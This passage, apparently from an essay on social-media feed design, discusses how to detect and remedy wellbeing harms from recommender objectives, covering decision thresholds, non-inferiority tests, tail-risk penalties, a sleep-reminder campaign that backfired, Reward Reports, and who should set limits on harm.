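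An experiment can show that a feed harms teenagers as a group without showing that it harmed a particular teenager. Suppose a feed raises the share of teenagers who become depressed in a year from 20% to 22%, without preventing any cases. A large enough experiment could establish that increase beyond reasonable doubt. But the feed would have caused only two in every 22 cases, or about 9%, so a jury that knew nothing else about a depressed teenager should not conclude that the feed probably caused her depression. Her lawyers would need evidence about her, such as her mental health before she joined and what she watched afterwards.

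A regulator can also find a violation without evidence of either kind of harm. A company that never examined a risk would break Article 34 even if its feed later turned out to be harmless. A company that assessed its risks carefully could still lose a lawsuit over a user its safeguards failed to protect.

The experiment on X that found no detectable effect of its algorithm on adults' wellbeing is compatible with the Los Angeles verdict. It measured an average effect among adults over seven weeks on one platform, while the jury considered years of one person's childhood on two others. Kaley's case also doesn't show how many teenagers have been harmed. People sue when they believe an app has hurt them, so even if all the thousands of similar plaintiffs won, the verdicts wouldn't show how common such harm is among users who never sued.

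## Deciding when to revise an objective and what to change

A company rarely has proof that its objective harms users, so it has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to change it. If it replaces a harmless objective, people may get a slightly worse feed for no reason, but if it keeps a harmful one, the harm continues.

### How much evidence is enough

Let p be the probability that the objective is harmful, C the cost of replacing a harmless objective, and H the cost of keeping a harmful one. On average, it is better to change the objective if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

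p > C/(C + H)

In this invented example, replacing a harmless objective costs users 10 units of value over a year.

| Harm if the objective is bad | H | Change if the chance of harm exceeds | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 50% | 9 |
| Severe, but ends when the objective changes | 40 | 20% | 2.25 |
| Severe, and lasts after the objective changes | 190 | 5% | None |

The last column assumes that one new objective in ten is harmful, so the odds of harm start at 1 to 9. The company should act on a mild harm once the odds reach 1 to 1, which takes evidence that is nine times as likely if the objective is harmful as if it is harmless. The lasting harm amounts to 40 during the year and another 150 afterwards, perhaps because people have formed habits that outlast the feed, so the initial 10% chance is enough to act on without further evidence.

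The company can also run a test before committing. Suppose both losses build up evenly over the year, and a three-month test would settle the question. If the harm ends when the objective changes, the expected loss during the test is 0.1 × 10 = 1 from keeping the old objective and 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 from switching. If the harm lasts, the expected loss from keeping the old objective rises to 4.75, while the loss from switching is still 2.25. The test is worthwhile in both cases, but if the harm lasts, the company should first move most users to the alternative and keep the old objective only for a small holdout.

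People will disagree about C and H, and the formula can't settle that, but it does show why a company shouldn't demand the same proof for every harm. The usual 5% significance level doesn't depend on C or H.

### Setting a limit and ruling out worse

A company can put a limit on harm into its launch rules by making wellbeing a guardrail metric. A new objective passes if the data rule out a loss beyond the limit, meaning that the whole 95% range for its effect is on the safe side. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. In the table, the limit is a loss of 0.03 SD, and three tests of different sizes all estimate a loss of 0.01 SD.

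| People per group | 95% range for the effect | Significant harm? | Harm beyond the limit ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.072 to +0.052 | No | No |
| 50,000 | −0.022 to +0.002 | No | Yes |
| 200,000 | −0.016 to −0.004 | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test showed no statistically significant harm, but its data are compatible with a loss more than twice the limit. Although the largest test showed statistically significant harm, the objective still passes because the harm is almost certainly small.

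A company that launches any change whose test shows no statistically significant harm has a reason to run small tests, because they are less likely to detect harm. With 2,000 people per group, a test would miss a true loss of 0.05 SD about two times in three. Under the non-inferiority rule, a test that is too small to rule out an unacceptable loss counts against the launch.

Small permitted losses can also add up. Ten launches could each make users 0.01 SD worse off and still pass, for a total loss of 0.1 SD. The company should therefore also compare the current feed with a holdout that has stayed on an old version. KGI wants platforms to continuously run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, which would catch much of this gradual loss.

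### Harm that an average hides

An average loss of 0.01 SD would be within the limit above, but it could come from 5% of users losing 0.2 SD while nobody else is affected. For those users, the loss is about three-quarters as large as the average benefit of psychological treatment.

Such a harm is much easier to detect if the company knows which users to test. It would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the average loss among all users, but only about 390 per group if it could test the affected 5% alone. If it can only narrow the test to users of whom half are affected, it needs about 1,600 per group. For countries outside the United States, KGI recommends that platforms measure harms to at-risk populations and publish the results.

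Designers can also limit what the most exposed users see. Singh and colleagues (2021), whose method Stray and colleagues summarise, ranked users by the proportion of "unhealthy" items each received, then penalised the average proportion among those ranked highest. Statisticians call this average over the worst cases the conditional value at risk.

Suppose one ranking gives 95 users a feed with 1% unhealthy items and five users a feed with 41%, while another gives all 100 users a feed with 4%. The first has the lower average, 3% against 4%, but its five most exposed users get about ten times the share of unhealthy items they would get under the second.

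*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the method as maximising positive feedback while limiting cumulative exposure to health risk. According to Stray and colleagues, it reduced the proportion of unhealthy items both on average and in the worst cases. This is evidence about exposure, and the most exposed users aren't necessarily the most vulnerable. Someone with an eating disorder may be harmed more by a feed that is 10% diet videos than a film fan is by one that is 60% violent films.

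Exposure can also change what people want to see. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model users whose interests shift in response to recommendations, and look for the best trade-off between clicks and harm once those interests have settled. In a simulation that started from real film data, their policies outperformed the baselines on clicks and harm together. The simulation can't show how quickly real users' interests shift, which a company would need to know before relying on the method.

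*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that if a system penalises harmful content only temporarily, that content can spread again once the penalty fades. Suppose a diet video scores 0.6 and a cooking video scores 0.2. A complaint subtracts 0.5 from the diet video, which drops to 0.1 and ranks below the cooking video. If the penalty halves within a week, the diet video's score rises to 0.35 and it ranks first again.

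The paper proposes checking for this by exposing the system to harmful content, waiting for the penalty to fade, and presenting the same situation again without letting the system learn in between. If the content spreads again, the penalty only postponed the problem.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Messick's question of whether a harm comes from a fault in the measure helps to narrow down the remedy.

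| What the investigation finds | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formula gives a signal the wrong weight | Reweight the signal | Facebook set the weight of angry reactions to zero |
| The formula leaves out part of what users value | Add a signal | YouTube added star ratings to watch time |
| People rarely complain about items they regret | Replace the anchor | Use survey answers in place of "See less often" |
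| The score is accurate, but ignores people the post affects | Redefine the construct | Count the distress of a pupil whom classmates mock |
| No signal is reliable for some users or topics | Stop optimising for them | Give those users a feed without personalisation |

Reweighting is usually the remedy that takes the least work because engineers can keep their existing models. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, show how to do it for a newspaper whose editors want a particular mix of topics. The method multiplies each article's predicted probability by its topic's desired share divided by its current share, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If crime's current share is 40% and editors want 20%, the method halves every crime article's probability before rescaling. Readers who favor crime stories still get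 more of them than other readers do.

Kruse and colleagues tested the method on past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Aiming for the editors' own mix of topics slightly improved predictions of what people would click, while aiming for equal shares of every topic generally made them worse. The method brought the total mix across all readers closer to the editors' target, but individual readers' lists changed little. Their average distance from the target fell only from 3.80 to 3.42, where zero is a perfect match. A platform worried about a few users with extreme feeds would also need a limit for each person.

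Stopping optimisation altogether is the least targeted remedy. KGI recommends that minors' default feeds not be personalised if a platform has too little information about what gives them long-term value. For adults, stopping optimisation can remove content they want, as Facebook's broad demotion of sensitive topics did.

Whichever remedy designers choose, they should check that it changes what people see, which Facebook's halving of bad posts' scores sometimes failed to do.

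### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Companies often respond to harm by adding a reminder or a warning without changing the objective. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how this went wrong on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and to go to sleep. For about a week, it raised the scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder.

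Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. The campaign group used the app 14.75% more between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender new data on people's tastes. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they would watch them. With the new data, it recommended more celebrity videos and more from related categories, such as games and sports. The categories that gained most tended to be those already recommended to celebrity fans. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

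The evidence that use rose is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose only from about 2.03% to 2.06% during the campaign, which seems far too little to explain the extra night use by itself. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people more attached to the app. They estimate that night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. That is a surprisingly large effect for one video of under 30 seconds, so the result needs replication.

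They didn't measure sleep or wellbeing, so the campaign may not have harmed anyone. But it failed at its stated purpose, plausibly because the platform's objective rewarded predicted viewing and other engagement, so any new information about what people liked helped the software keep them watching. The platform could have kept reactions to the reminders out of the training data, or stopped rewarding viewing in the early hours. The breaks that the European Commission wants TikTok to introduce will need a similar check, over months and with a control group.

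### Making revision routine

A company that reviews its objective only after a scandal will have to define harm while under pressure to deny it. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose that designers write down what a system optimises before launch and keep updating the document afterwards. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents the idea as a tool for regulators as well as designers.

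A Reward Report has six sections, which cover basic details, the goals of optimisation, the people affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plan for maintenance. Designers list the measures in the objective. They also list "oversight metrics", which they monitor but do not optimise, and explain why they left these out of the objective. For a feed, the objective might include predicted comments, and the oversight metrics might include teenagers' reports of bullying. If bullying then rises, the company would find it hard to claim that nobody had thought it was relevant.

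The maintenance section gives a date for the next review and lists "update triggers", events that require an earlier one. Gilbert and colleagues give the examples of a safety measure crossing a set threshold and a group with the power to require an audit demanding one. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

They illustrate the format with systems that include a film recommender and Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, but they don't test whether it leads to better decisions. A company could fill in every section and still ignore its own triggers. The triggers would be more useful if each one named an action, a deadline and a person responsible. For a feed, they might look like this:

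| Trigger, compared with a holdout | Action |
|---|---|
| Complaints per post rise by 10% | Find the cause within two weeks |
| The share of under-18s who report seeing self-harm content rises by one percentage point | Restore the old ranking for under-18s, then investigate |
| After 12 months, the data can't rule out a wellbeing loss of 0.03 SD | Enlarge the test and stop further changes to the weights |

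The first trigger requires only an investigation, since complaints can rise for harmless reasons. The second requires action before the cause is known because the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse.

Triggers also produce false alarms. If a company checks 20 independent measures each month at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse by luck. A false alarm that takes up two weeks of an engineer's time is acceptable, but the company should ask for stronger evidence before rebuilding the whole formula. Because the company cannot foresee every harm, it also has good reason to let people outside the team demand an audit.

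KGI also proposes that platforms publish the aggregated results of their holdouts and that independent auditors check them. Platforms would also disclose the measures they use to judge their product teams, and KGI says that a team judged solely and consistently on engagement should be "cause for alarm". This disclosure is perhaps the most useful, because a team has little reason to find harm if fixing it would cost the team its bonus. Audits matter here too, because a company could easily publish one set of targets and use another.

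KGI also asks platforms to disclose the weights in their formulas, but only by quartile, partly because companies could claim that the exact numbers are trade secrets. Quartiles would show which signals matter most, but not whether a signal's weight is large enough to change the order of posts. In the invented formula at the start, a "see less" weight of −50 changed the order of the two posts and a weight of −30 would not have, yet both could fall in the same quartile.

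Outside surveys of regret could prompt a review. KGI cites a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted that of YouTube or Netflix. Regretting that an app exists is different from regretting how it ranks posts, so a poll like this is a reason to investigate further but can't identify the remedy.

### Who should decide

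Engineers can estimate how likely a harm is, but choosing a limit of 0.03 SD, or deciding how much enjoyment to give up for less bullying, is a value judgement. Companies currently make most of these judgements. They have the data and understand the system, but they also profit from engagement.

Users could decide for themselves by choosing among feeds. KGI wants every platform to offer an easily accessible alternative designed for long-term value. It warns that if the only alternative is a poor chronological feed, people will switch back and the company can claim they prefer engagement ranking. The choice also has to last. According to the newsletter article *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, a Dutch court ordered Meta to make its non-profiling feeds persistent and called Meta's practice of switching users back a "dark pattern". Someone still has to choose the default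 feed, because most people keep it.

Regulators can force a reluctant company to act, and European law already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks. But regulators are poorly placed to set individual weights, which change often and should differ between apps. They can more usefully require limits on harm and check the tests.

A panel of users could help set those limits. Stray and colleagues discuss "digital juries" and citizens' assemblies as ways to make a platform's measures more legitimate. They also describe a small working example, in which representatives of the people affected helped build a system that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. KGI similarly suggests that small groups of users could deliberate in depth about what has long-term value, and that platforms could apply the results to everyone.

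A panel would have time to weigh evidence that most users never see. But a feed's users are far more varied than the people a food bank serves, and a company that chooses the panel and its briefing papers could steer the panel's decisions. An outside body should therefore select the members at random, with extra places for groups at greater risk. The panel would set the limits, engineers would find designs that meet them, and auditors would check the results.

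### Paternalism, cost and commercial incentives

The paternalism objection is that people choose what to watch, and nobody should overrule them for their own good. It is strongest when a company or regulator decides what is good for people without asking them. KGI answers that evidence of long-term value should come from what users, or a representative group of them, explicitly say they want. A company respects a user's choice better by showing her fewer diet videos when she asks for fewer than by following her viewing time.

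That answer doesn't cover an adult who, after reflection, still asks for something that may harm her. A platform could tell her about the risk and ask again, and in most cases it should then respect her choice. The case for overriding a user's choice is strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible, especially if the user is a child.

A more practical objection is that long holdouts and large surveys are expensive, and people in a holdout miss out on improvements. An app with 50,000 users that keeps 1% of them in a holdout would have an 80% chance of detecting a wellbeing effect only if the effect were at least 0.13 SD, which is twice the benefit of quitting Facebook. Requiring such a test makes little sense. Small companies could instead adopt designs that larger ones have tested and published, and use complaints and interviews to find severe harms. The largest platforms already run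 experiments on their users all the time, so the extra cost for them is mostly in surveying those users about their wellbeing.

The commercial objection is that companies will not give up engagement voluntarily. In the first example, if a company added 90 units of its own lost revenue to the cost of changing the objective wrongly, the chance of severe harm needed to justify acting would rise from 20% to 71%. For lasting harm, it would rise from 5% to 34%. Sometimes a better feed pays for itself, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Google's cut in mobile advertising seem to have done. But a company that acts alone may lose users to competitors that don't act, as the experiment on hiding toxic posts suggests. A limit on harm that applied to every large platform would remove much of that disadvantage.
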